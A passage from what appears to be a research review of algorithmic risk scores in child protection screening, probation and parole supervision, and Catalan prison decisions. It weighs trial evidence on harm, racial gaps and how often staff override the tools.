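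Much of this difference may come from which years each study uses as the period before the launch. Stapleton and colleagues start in January 2015, when the gap was about 8 points on their measure, while Rittenhouse and colleagues start in 2010 and find an average gap of 11. Rittenhouse and colleagues also count a report as Black if it involves any Black child, whereas Stapleton and colleagues count each child separately. The gap was unusually small in the last full quarter before the launch, so the tool appears to have had no effect when measured against that quarter alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues find no steady trend before the launch, which suggests that the small gap was a temporary dip. But it is reasonable to ask how much of the 3.3 points depends on the older years.

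The effect on the overall gap in investigations also shrank with time, as the gap fell sharply in 2016 and then rebounded in the yearly estimates. The effect on high-risk families lasted, whereas officials in Kentucky, Virginia and Travis County who received a score or a recommendation gradually returned toward their old habits. The effect of Allegheny's high-risk default may have lasted because screeners cannot dismiss a high-risk report without involving a supervisor, although one county's experience is weak evidence for that.

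The published estimates are also smaller than the ones the county has publicized. In April 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote in a summary of the research that the tool had cut the gap in investigations of the highest-risk families by 83 percent and the gap in removals by 73 percent. Those figures come from an earlier version of the study, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2023). The figures published in 2026, which supersede them, are 65 and 48 percent. The two removal figures are not strictly comparable, because the 73 percent figure covers only families the county investigated and the 48 percent figure covers all discretionary reports.

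A deeper disagreement is over whether removing a child from home is a good measure of harm. The tool predicts removal, and Rittenhouse and colleagues use removal to decide which dismissals were mistakes. They acknowledge that this treats every removal as a response to real maltreatment. They argue that the before-and-after comparison still works because, although courts and investigators may err, the tool is unlikely to have changed how often they do.

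That reply works better for the comparison over time than for the comparison between groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which reports about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children who faced the same danger at home. If Allegheny's system has a similar bias, some Black children have high scores because officials are more likely to remove them, not because their parents are more likely to harm them. Some of the gap that looks justified by risk would then be unfair too. Cheng and colleagues add that screeners are trying to judge a child's safety, not to predict whether a judge will order a removal, so grading them on removals measures them against a goal they do not have.

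### Objections and the county's replies

Critics object first that the data cover poor families more fully, because they use public clinics and other county services, which leave records, while richer families see private therapists, who leave none. The county has replied that, for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. It has also stopped using benefits as an input. But the tool still uses jail, court and child welfare records, some of which a family with money can avoid, so the reply addresses only part of the objection.

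*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit hosted by the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that building a model involves political decisions, which shape the setting where people use it. One example is the county's decision to raise the limit for the low-risk default from scores below 10 to scores of up to 12, which gave more families a presumption of dismissal although no family's risk had changed. The county says staff feedback and its own data analysis have influenced such policies.

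Others fear that the county will eventually let the tool decide, for example to save money. Cheng and colleagues name the writer Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform among them. County leaders have said that the tool never fully automates decisions. Critics have a reason to hold them to that, because every version of the algorithm acting alone in the table of revised figures would have produced a wider racial gap than the workers did.

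A separate team held discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others. Participants said that such tools extend surveillance of families, repeat existing racism and use money that would do more good if families received it directly. The county answered that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on narrower racial gaps, and that some complaints were about the child welfare system as a whole. The first point is fair, but a county that investigated Black and white families at equal rates could still investigate too many of both, and evidence about gaps does not address the objection about spending.

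The county also argues that critics should compare the tool with the alternatives other agencies use, mostly checklists that workers fill in by hand. It cites a California study by Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, which tested a model based on Allegheny's. Of the 7 percent of children whom the model ranked as riskiest, 74.9 percent entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of the same number ranked as riskiest by a widely used checklist. This is good evidence that the model predicts removal better than the checklist does, but it gives people who doubt that removal is the right outcome to predict much less reason to prefer the model.

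## Randomised trials of risk scores in child protection

The studies of Allegheny County disagree partly because nobody can observe what its screeners would have done after 2016 without the tool. A randomised trial can show what screeners do without a score by hiding it for randomly chosen families. Researchers have run at least three such trials in US child protection agencies, two in Colorado and one in Pennsylvania. All three tools came from the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand. Rhema Vaithianathan, who works there, helped build Allegheny's tool.

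### A Colorado county that hid half the scores

The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe the most detailed trial in *Better Together?* (latest version February 2026). They ran it from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, which they do not name.

Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers reviewed the new reports. One member looked up the family's history while another typed notes, and the team then decided together whether to send an investigator. Teams sent one for about 30 percent of the children.

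For about half of the families, the team could also open a screen that gave each child a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the household's highest score most prominently. Like Allegheny's tool, the score estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5 percent, a 15 meant 14 percent and a 20 meant 48 percent. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, which staff could look up anyway, and did not use the new allegation.

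The tool made no recommendation and had no default. Staff could ignore it, but they wrote the score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available. The county had trained them not to decide by the score alone. For example, a family with no history may score low, but state law requires an investigation if a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A family with a long history may score high even when the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

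The lottery assigned households rather than individual reports, so if a family drew "no score", teams were not meant to see its score during the trial, however often people reported the family. The analysis follows 4,681 children from 2,832 reports, starting with each child's first report in the trial. Software errors disrupted some assignments. Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children whose original assignments were overwritten, and another 80 children moved from the group without scores to the group with them.

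### Fewer hospital visits

Grimon and Mills evaluated the teams' decisions using statewide hospital records, which the agency does not control. They counted six kinds of visit that researchers have linked to maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. The categories overlap, so one visit can count in more than one.

| Kind of visit, per 100 children | Score hidden | Change with the score |
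|---|---|---|
| High-priority, such as an emergency | 54.3 | −6.9 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 |
| Emergency visit that earlier care could have prevented | 13.7 | −1.6 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Maltreatment recorded by the hospital | 1.2 | −0.2 |

Every kind of visit became less common, and injury visits fell by 21 percent. (The August 2025 version of *Better Together?* reported a 29 percent fall.) But none of the six changes is statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference in injuries this large about 7 percent of the time.

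The researchers therefore combined the six kinds of visit into a harm index. For each kind, they subtracted the average for children without scores from the child's count, then divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the counts vary between children. They averaged the six results and rescaled the average in the same way. Children whose scores the teams could see were 0.05 standard deviations lower on this index, a difference that is just statistically significant. For comparison, children whom the county removed to foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others.

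Before the trial, Grimon and Mills registered a plan that listed the kinds of visit but not how to combine them. Most other ways of combining them give similar results, but a simple count of separate visits fell by 13 percent, and a difference that large would arise by chance 10 percent of the time if the scores had no effect. The plan also omitted the most striking result, that 0.6 percent of children with scores had extremely high harm, compared with 1.5 percent of those without. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record such plans, lists the investigation rate and the time per decision among the trial's primary outcomes, and neither changed significantly.

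### Better choices at the same scores

If the tool reduced harm, it did not do so by leading teams to investigate more high-scoring families. At every score, teams investigated about the same share of children whether or not they could see the score, and the total number of investigations did not rise. An earlier draft reported a slight shift away from high-scoring children, but Grimon and Mills later traced it to 544 children whose cases went to overflow teams that did not use the tool.

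Teams may have had reasons for their choices even where the pattern is flat. The law and the caller's allegation often determine whether a team investigates, and the score does not take the allegation into account. Many high-scoring families also had an open case already, and the agency had investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score within the past year, so another visit might do little for them. The score predicts which children are in danger but does not predict which children an investigation would help, a distinction Imai and colleagues also draw for bail decisions.

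Suppose two families both score 18. A caller complains that the first family's house is untidy, and another caller reports that a violent former partner has moved back in with the second. A team that investigates only the second family makes a better choice than a team that investigates only the first, but both teams have the same investigation rate for families who score 18.

Grimon and Mills tested for this kind of improvement by looking at the children whom teams decided not to investigate. In an invented example, a lottery splits 200 children into two groups of 100, and in each group 20 children will be injured unless someone investigates. Each group's team investigates 30 children. The team without the score finds eight of the 20, leaving 12 injuries among the 70 children it did not investigate. The team with the score finds 12, leaving eight injuries. Because the groups started out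 alike, fewer injuries among the children not investigated mean that the team chose better.

When teams in the trial had the risk score, the children they dismissed later averaged 0.06 standard deviations lower on the harm index than children dismissed without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Investigators, who generally did not see the score, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children teams sent them when the score was available and 6 percent when it was not.

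### What the teams wrote down

Grimon and Mills think the score helped by redirecting staff's attention. It condensed a long family history into one number, so staff could spend less effort piecing the history together and more on what had changed and who was looking after the child. If they are right, a score can improve decisions even when staff don't follow it.

Grimon and Mills used a statistical model to sort the teams' typed notes into 131 topics, then tested whether the topics could be used to tell which teams had seen a score. Given one report with a score and one without, predictions based on the topics identified the one with the score about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The score therefore seems to have slightly changed what teams discussed.

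Word counts from the notes suggest how discussions changed when the score was available. The share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59 percent, and the share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose by 4.3 points from 65 percent. The increase in words about time came among children with middling or high scores, who had more history for the team to compare with the present.

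This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers chose the words to fit their idea of how the tool might work, and only the increase in words about time is statistically significant. The screen also listed every child in the family, so note-takers might have mentioned siblings more often even if the team gave them no more thought.

The reductions in harm fit the explanation, because they appeared almost entirely in complicated cases. In the half of cases where the notes showed uncertainty, the harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, and in the rest it did not change. The reductions were also concentrated in cases with long discussions and in those where the child had recently visited a hospital. However, children in complicated cases also suffered more harm, so there was more room for improvement whatever the mechanism.

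The screen may simply have reminded the team to consider the family's past, and almost any number may have had the same effect. For 11 percent of the children assigned to have scores, the team tried to open the score and could not, and these children did no better than those without scores. This counts against the reminder explanation, but the group is too small to rule it out.

### Would the score have done better alone?

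State law did not allow a trial group in which the algorithm made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills simulated one in which the 30 percent of children with the highest scores would be investigated. Some outcomes for this simulated group are missing, as they are for jailed defendants.

When the simulated algorithm's decision differed from the staff's, the researchers had to assume its outcome, and their assumptions favored the algorithm. They assumed that dismissing a child whom staff had investigated would have done no harm, and they tried a range of possible benefits from investigating a child whom staff had dismissed. Even so, for benefits of a realistic size, staff with the score did slightly better than the simulated algorithm, though the difference was not statistically significant.

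They also asked whether the county should have required investigations for the highest scores, as Allegheny does by default. Among children who would have scored 20 but were dismissed by teams without the score, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Among those dismissed by teams with the score, it was only 0.1 above average. Mandatory investigations for this group would therefore have prevented much less harm once staff could see the score, and would have required many more visits.

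### Douglas County and a county with morning-only scores

In 2025, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published the results of a trial of a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. The trial by Grimon and Mills also took place in Colorado and used a tool from the same developer, but *Better Together?* describes the two as separate trials at different agencies. The two models may have been trained on some of the same state records.

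The Douglas County trial randomly assigned scores to teams on particular days instead of to families, so a family could be discussed without a score one week and with one the next. If half of the meetings have scores, a family reported three times has a seven in eight chance that at least one team sees its score. This makes it hard to compare how families with and without scores are doing months later. According to *Better Together?*, an earlier version of the results showed slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. Partly because the pandemic disrupted it, the trial was too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children.

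Recordings of the meetings help explain the modest effects. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, some with scores and some without. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they usually attributed the difference to the tool's emphasis on the family's past. The researchers found only two decisions that staff changed because of a high score.

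That count would miss the effect that Grimon and Mills propose, because a caseworker who sees a score and then asks who has custody would probably not describe the resulting decision as a response to the score. But one would also expect only two changed decisions if the tool made almost no difference, and Douglas County has no hospital results that could distinguish the two explanations.

A software limitation in another western county created something close to a trial. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, report that the county could show the score to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, with a difference-in-differences design like those used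 for Kentucky and Allegheny.

Morning teams, who saw the risk scores, investigated fewer low-risk reports. When they did act, they more often chose a less intrusive assessment over a full investigation. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. The effects were small and strongest in the early months, as in Travis County. They may have faded because staff lost interest. But if the same people worked in both sessions and learned from the morning scores, their afternoon decisions would also have become more like their morning ones, which would shrink the measured effect.

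### Northampton County: more help and more removals

Northampton County, Pennsylvania, commissioned a tool that predicts a family's future involvement with child welfare. Under the plan described in the Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool*, supervisors would keep using their own professional judgment. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated the tool's risk score in a randomized trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received the score alongside the usual case records.

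When child protection supervisors had the risk score, children with the highest predicted risk received more services and entered foster care more often, while little changed for children at lower risk. There were also fewer new maltreatment reports about the children afterward.

The fall in new reports is encouraging, but reports are a weaker measure of safety than hospital records. Part of the fall could result directly from the extra foster placements, because teachers and neighbors have less reason to report parents whose child has left home. Reports also depend on who sees the child. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, new reports by police fell by 12.5 percent and those by education staff rose by 7.6 percent, although neither change was statistically significant.

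The extra placements also make the tool's accuracy harder to check later. If supervisors place more high-scoring children in foster care because of their scores, those children will have more contact with child welfare, and the score will look more accurate even if it is no better at identifying children in danger.

The four studies found changes in different parts of the risk scale:

| Study | Who saw the score | Decisions that changed |
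|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills, Colorado | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Which children they investigated, but not how many or at which scores |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues, Douglas County | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Some change in investigation rates |
| Haim and Vaithianathan, western county (no lottery) | Morning teams deciding whether to investigate | Fewer investigations of low-risk reports |
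| Baron and colleagues, Northampton County | Supervisors deciding which cases need closer scrutiny | More services and foster placements for children at highest risk |

The stage of the case may explain some of this. A team deciding whether to investigate has to apply the law to an allegation, and the Colorado scores didn't take the allegation into account. Decisions about services and placement come later and concern a longer period, so a prediction based on family history may seem more relevant to them. None of the three trials tested a default like Allegheny's, so they can't show whether a default would have larger or more lasting effects than the score alone.

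### Could the trials have detected a change in the racial gap?

When the teams that Grimon and Mills studied could not see the risk score, they investigated Black children about 19 percentage points more often than other children with the same score. When they could see it, the gap shrank by an estimated 13 points. Almost all of the change came from children with below-median scores, for whom the gap fell from about 43 points to nearly zero. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led staff to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

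But only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, and some of the groups behind the low-score result contain little more than 20 of them. That result is statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when the researchers add race information from hospital records or use their originally planned method, which treats the score as a scale instead of splitting it at the median. The estimated 13-point fall for all Black children is compatible with anything from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 8. The gap in harm between Black and other children also narrowed, but that estimate is even less certain.

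The simulation's results are firmer for larger groups. Automatically investigating the highest-scoring cases would have included significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without the score. As in Allegheny, the algorithm alone would have produced wider gaps than staff did when using it.

Baron and colleagues found no evidence that Northampton's score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. How reassuring that is depends on the size of change that such a trial could detect. For a yes-or-no decision, a rough formula is:

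smallest detectable change in the gap ≈ 2.8 × √[p × (1 − p) × (4 ÷ B + 4 ÷ W)]

Here, p is the share of children who receive the decision, B is the number of Black children and W is the number of other children. The formula assumes that half of each group has a score. The 2.8 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of finding a real change of that size.

Suppose staff make the decision for 30 percent of the children in a trial of 4,752. If a tenth of the children are Black, the smallest detectable change in the gap between Black children and others is about 12 percentage points. If half are Black, which gives the most precise comparison, it is about 7 points. Real trials are less precise because siblings usually share a decision. For the Colorado trial, the formula gives 20 points, but the margin of error that Grimon and Mills report implies about 30.

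In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points. Neither the Colorado trial nor a trial the size of Northampton's could reliably detect a change that small, whether the gap narrowed or widened. By the same formula, detecting it would take a trial of about 24,000 children if half were Black, and about 67,000 if a tenth were.

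## Overrides by probation, parole and prison staff

Judges and call screeners override a score by choosing a different action, but probation and parole officers can often change the risk label itself. These officers supervise people in the community after a conviction or a release from prison, and the label determines how closely they supervise each person, including how often the person must report. Correctional agencies call a change to the label a "professional override".

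After an override, the file contains two risk labels, the tool's and the officer's, and researchers can test which one better predicts new arrests. Almost everyone under supervision lives in the community, so researchers can see who was arrested again, whatever their label. Bail researchers, by contrast, can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But closer supervision may change how people behave, which complicates the comparison between the two labels.

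### Policy overrides and discretionary overrides

*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) describes cases that overrides are meant for. An officer might raise a person's risk level because the tool leaves out something that drives their offending, or lower it because someone with a high score is physically incapacitated.

US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 items worth up to 18 points. Scores of 0 to 5 are classed as low risk, 6 to 9 as low/moderate, 10 to 12 as moderate, and 13 or more as high. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of override. Policy overrides are for four groups listed in federal court policy: people convicted of sex offenses, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and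 young people with extensive criminal histories. Discretionary overrides are for any other reason, and the officer must justify them fully in writing. A supervisor must approve both kinds, and under the policy overrides should be rare.

Suppose a man scores 4 points, which the tool labels low risk. If he has been convicted of a sex offense, his officer can use a policy override to label him high risk, even if nothing else about him is worrying. To make the same change because of concerns about his drinking, the officer needs a discretionary override and a written explanation. Virginia's sex offender instrument, by contrast, allowed longer sentences only for people with high scores.

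### Federal probation: what happened to people moved up

Cohen and colleagues, two of whom work for the federal courts' administrative office, studied 259,571 people first assessed with the PCRA between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk label for 10.6 percent of them. Discretionary overrides affected 5.1 percent of everyone assessed, sex offense overrides 4.8 percent and other policy overrides 0.7 percent.

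About 99 percent of the overrides raised the label. The tool had rated about 22,000 people as high risk, and officers lowered the label for only 33 of them. Officers moved about 17,000 other people into the high group, increasing its size by more than three-quarters. Discretionary overrides usually raised a person by one level. Sex offense overrides put 93 percent of the people who received them in the top group, including most of those the tool had rated as low risk.

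The table shows the percentage of people rearrested within two years. The first column covers people without overrides, matched to people with overrides on factors including criminal history, age, race, sex and district. Its figures are approximate because they are calculated from the study's rounded regression results.

| Risk label | Similar people without an override | People with an override, by the tool's label | People with an override, by the officer's label |
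|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Low/moderate | 18 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 29 | 27.9 | 16.9 |
| High | 39 | 18.2 (only 33 people) | 16.9 |

People with overrides were rearrested about as often as others the tool had given the same label. Those whom officers had moved into the high-risk group were rearrested less than half as often as people whose scores had put them there. An earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016), also found that people with overrides reoffended at about the rate of their original risk group.

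The overrides therefore made the labels less accurate. On the random-pair measure, counting ties as half, the tool's label scored 67 percent and the officer's label 56 percent. Discretionary overrides reduced accuracy slightly, from 67 to 63 percent. Sex offense overrides reduced it from 66 to 51 percent, barely better than chance, because nearly everyone ended up with the same label. These figures cover only the people with overrides, so the loss across the whole system was smaller.

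One possible defense of the officers is that they correctly identified dangerous people and then kept them from reoffending by supervising them closely. Cohen and colleagues reject this because the overall rearrest rate is 15 percent under both sets of labels, but the rate has to be the same because both sets describe the same people. The comparison with similar people who had no override is better evidence against the defense, because it shows neither extra risk nor a benefit from supervision. However, both could have existed and canceled each other out.

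### Counting the same facts twice

The reasons officers wrote down help explain the loss of accuracy. Among the discretionary overrides for which Cohen and colleagues could identify a reason, 25 percent involved drug and alcohol problems, 14 percent mental health, and 12 percent each noncompliance and a violent history. More than half of the reasons concerned things that the PCRA already measures, such as substance abuse, criminal history and employment. An officer who raises someone's risk level because of one of these factors counts that factor twice, as Green and Chen's online participants did with defendants' arrest records.

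Counting a fact twice is a mistake only if the tool already gives it the right weight. Officers may think that the PCRA gives too little weight to serious addiction, and their notes often described long histories of drug use and failures to seek treatment. If they were right, people with discretionary overrides should have been arrested more often than others with the same score, but the table shows little sign of that for overrides as a whole.

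Officers sometimes raised a person's risk label because the person had to wear a location monitor or owed restitution, which made the case more work. These labels reflected workload rather than risk, so it is not surprising that they predicted arrests poorly.

Some officers overrode scores for people convicted of sex offenses to err on the side of caution, because they believed that general risk tools do not work for this group or that its members cannot be treated. Later federal research found that the PCRA does predict general and violent reoffending in this group, and that many of its members are arrested less often than other people under supervision. The courts have since changed the policy, and officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a supervision level.

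White people were 35 percent of the people assessed but 54 percent of those who received these overrides, while Black people were 35 percent of the people assessed and 25 percent of those who received them. Officers therefore overrode the label for about 16 percent of white people and 8 percent of Black people. Much of the difference comes from sex offense overrides, 68 percent of which involved white people. The rates of discretionary overrides were closer, at about 6 percent for white people and 5 percent for Black people. These figures don't show the racial gap in override rates among people with the same score. People whose label is already high also can't be raised as far.

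### Ontario, and tools for young people

Ontario uses a version of the Level of Service Inventory, a widely used Canadian questionnaire about a person's record and circumstances. Orton and colleagues examined the files of 40,539 people there. Staff overrode the risk label in 15.4 percent of cases, and 94.1 percent of those overrides raised it. The use of overrides varied with gender, race and type of offense, and the adjusted labels generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals.

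The research began as Orton's master's thesis, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), which breaks down the loss of accuracy by type of offense. For people convicted of violent or sexual offenses, the original labels predicted new offenses in general, new violent offenses and new nonviolent offenses significantly better than the labels after overrides. For people convicted of nonviolent offenses, the two sets of labels did equally well.

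New sexual offenses were a partial exception. The adjusted labels predicted them slightly better than the originals for people convicted of violent or sexual offenses, although the difference was not statistically significant. Most studies, including the federal one, count any new arrest as a failure. An officer who raises a label out of fear of a rare but very serious crime may be right about that crime even if the new label predicts rearrest poorly. The Ontario evidence for this is weak, but it's a reason not to judge sex offense overrides by general rearrest alone.

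*Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found that staff overrode the risk label for 35.1 percent of the people convicted of sex offenses and 15.1 percent of the others, and that the overrides reduced accuracy on every measure of reoffending. A 2015 study by the same team found a similar loss of accuracy for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people.

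Cohen and colleagues also review studies of adults in Canada (Guay and Parent, 2018), young people in Canada (Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) and young people in Ohio (McCafferty, 2015). The table lists their results with the others.

| People studied | Share overridden | Direction | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision (Cohen and colleagues) | 10.6% | 99% up | Lower |
| Ontario adults (Orton and colleagues) | 15.4% | 94% up | Generally lower |
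| Canadian adults (Guay and Parent) | 6.5% | 61% down | Lower among people with overrides |
| Canadian youth, sex offenses (Schmidt and colleagues) | 74% | All up | Lower |
| Canadian youth, other offenses (Schmidt and colleagues) | 41.6% | All up | Lower |
| Ohio youth (McCafferty) | 7% | Not given in the review | No significant change |

Most of the overrides Guay and Parent studied lowered the risk label, and accuracy still fell, so excessive caution can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. The Ohio result suggests that a modest number of overrides may do little harm, although the override rate there varied by county.

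The review does not break down overrides by race for young people. This gap is important because overrides were so common in Schmidt and colleagues' study. If staff change the labels of 74 percent of a group, their judgment matters more than the tool's score, and a racially neutral score would not guarantee equal treatment.

### Why most overrides go up

Many people start with a low-risk label, which an officer can only raise. Nearly half of the federal overrides involved people rated low risk. But this doesn't explain why officers lowered so few of the 22,000 high-risk labels. The rule that a supervisor must approve every override doesn't explain it either, because it applies whether the officer raises or lowers the label.

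The official categories are part of the explanation, since sex offenses, violence, severe mental illness and a long record at a young age are all reasons for more caution. Federal policy allows officers to lower a label, but none of its named categories describes someone who is safer than the score suggests, such as a person who has become seriously ill.

Blame probably matters too, since officers, like the bail judges McKay describes, are seldom found to have been too strict. *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, a guide from MHS, which publishes the Level of Service tools, notes that overrides can come under scrutiny after tragic and violent events. If an officer lowers someone's risk label and that person then commits a serious crime, the officer's decision is on record.

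Blame does not always lead to one-sided overrides. The bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied released people against the algorithm's advice almost as often as they detained them against it. One possible reason for the difference is that an extra monthly meeting imposes much less on a person than jail does, so a cautious officer may feel less need to justify requiring one. The federal and Canadian studies did not test this.

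### Parole in Georgia: a failed prediction or a prevented crime?

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) used the records of more than 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Powell works for the state agency that supervises them. Georgia's tool gives each person a score from 1 to 10. The recommended level of supervision is standard for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8 and specialized for 9 and 10. Officers can choose a stricter or more lenient level.

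The analysis covers 8,352 people whose scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9 were next to a boundary between two supervision levels. Officers followed the recommendation for 74 percent of them, chose a more lenient level for 15 percent and chose a stricter one for 11 percent. (The paper's summary of the cases swaps the last two figures, but its breakdown by supervision level and its averages match only the order given here.) Most overrides near these boundaries were lenient, unlike in the federal system.

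People with stricter overrides were also less likely to be arrested. Within three years, police had arrested 55 percent of them for a new offense, compared with 62 percent of people whose officers followed the recommendation and 63 percent of those with lenient overrides. After adjusting for different sets of personal characteristics, Assamidanov and Powell found that stricter overrides were associated with a reduction of 5 to 8 percentage points, while lenient overrides made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that officers use their discretion well, adding supervision where it prevents crime and reducing it where it does not.

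The federal study and the Georgia study interpret similar facts in opposite ways. Suppose an officer moves ten people from standard to high supervision. Four would have been arrested under standard supervision, but only two are arrested under high supervision. The override looks wrong as a prediction that these people were dangerous, because people rated high are usually arrested more often than that, but it worked as an attempt to prevent crime, because there were two fewer arrests. Which description is right depends on how many of the ten would have been arrested under standard supervision, which the records don't show.

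Georgia's data could have provided a good estimate of the overrides' effect because, according to Assamidanov and Powell, parolees were randomly assigned to officers. Researchers could have compared the parolees of officers who often choose stricter supervision with those of officers who seldom do, much as Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges. The paper's main regressions instead compare people who had overrides with people who didn't, and officers chose who was in each group.

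Assamidanov and Powell argue that this choice makes their estimate cautious, because officers were stricter with people who had more serious records and so should have been more likely to reoffend. The paper's own figures make this doubtful. People with stricter overrides had more violent convictions and had served longer in prison, but they were also slightly older and had fewer felony, property and drug arrests. Older people with fewer arrests are usually less likely to be arrested again. Officers may have been stricter with people who had committed serious crimes but seldom reoffend, as federal officers were with sex offenses. The estimated benefit also shrank from 8 to 5 points as the researchers accounted for more facts, so unrecorded facts might reduce it further.

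In Georgia, officers overrode scores near the boundaries between levels to choose a stricter level for about 13 percent of Black parolees and 9 percent of white parolees. This comparison does not hold people's records or scores constant, so it can't show whether officers treated similar people differently.

### Catalonia: staff who rarely change the result

In Catalonia, Spain, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to help decide on temporary leave, transfers between prisons and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes how psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each prisoner about every six months and fill in a form, which the software converts into risk labels. The short version has 10 items and the full version has 43. About 100 of the 750 people who use RisCanvi daily are "validators", who decide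 whether the label is right.

Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matches the software's in at least 95 percent of cases. That would put the override rate at 5 percent or less, not far below the rates in Ohio and among Guay and Parent's Canadian adults. But this is an official's estimate, and Euronews (2024) reported that the head of Eticas, an organization that audited RisCanvi, said there was no internal data on how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions. Eticas also found that frontline staff were confused about how the software arrives at a label.

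Martínez Cristóbal argues that RisCanvi has led professionals to set aside their own judgment because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. The 95 percent match rate between staff and the software fits that view, but staff could also agree because most of the software's labels are plainly right. The data company Dribia's official audit, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), found that most assessments were low risk for every outcome the tool predicts, so the two would often agree even without automation bias.

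How much the agreement matters depends on how often the software is wrong. Among people released in 2015 and followed until 2020, Dribia found that 72 percent of those who returned to prison for a violent offense had received a medium or low label for violent reoffending in the full version. The cutoffs limit the number of high labels to avoid false alarms, so the tool misses many people who reoffend. Without data on overrides, nobody can tell whether the validators caught any of these cases. Many prisoners also had no current label to override. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 79 percent of the prisoners involved in violent incidents from 2017 to 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

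Online experiments in 2020 and 2021 tested how 541 members of the public and 68 students and professionals, some of whom use RisCanvi at work, respond to the tool's advice. Participants read 11 case descriptions based on real prisoners and estimated the chance of a violent reoffense. Most then saw the prediction of a machine learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their answer. Advice generally improved accuracy. Among the students and professionals, average accuracy on the random-pair measure rose from 64 to 71 percent, but the algorithm alone scored 75 percent on the set of cases used after the study's first round.

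Criminology students and prison professionals revised their answers in 37 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for the public and 13 percent for data scientists. The professionals' willingness to take advice fits the low override rate, but few wanted to hand over the decision. Forty-eight percent wanted the software to suggest one risk level and an expert to be able to choose another, and 38 percent wanted the software to offer several options and the expert to set the level.

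In discussion groups afterward, some professionals said they adjusted their answers on the form. If they marked one item high, they might mark another lower so that the final label matched what they thought the person deserved. An example in Dribia's audit shows how a single answer could change the label. In the short version's score for violence inside prison, a sentenced prisoner starts at −3. A history of violence adds 3 points and a lack of money adds 2, for a total of 2, which is below the cutoff of 5, so the label is low. If the interviewer also marks a drug or alcohol problem, the total rises by 3 points to 5 and the label becomes high.

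The software's result would then match the staff's judgment because the staff had chosen the result, and the records would show no override. Cohen and colleagues expect the same if US agencies ban overrides, so they recommend using them sparingly rather than abolishing them. An override leaves the tool's original label on file, so researchers can check whether the staff or the tool was right.

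## Observation studies of how officials resist or reuse scores

Some Catalan prison staff adjusted their answers to get the label they wanted, which researchers know only because the staff told them. Interviews and courtroom observation can uncover reasons and habits that databases seldom record. But the samples are small, officials choose whether to take part, and people don't always know or admit why they made a decision.

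### Courts and police that kept their distance

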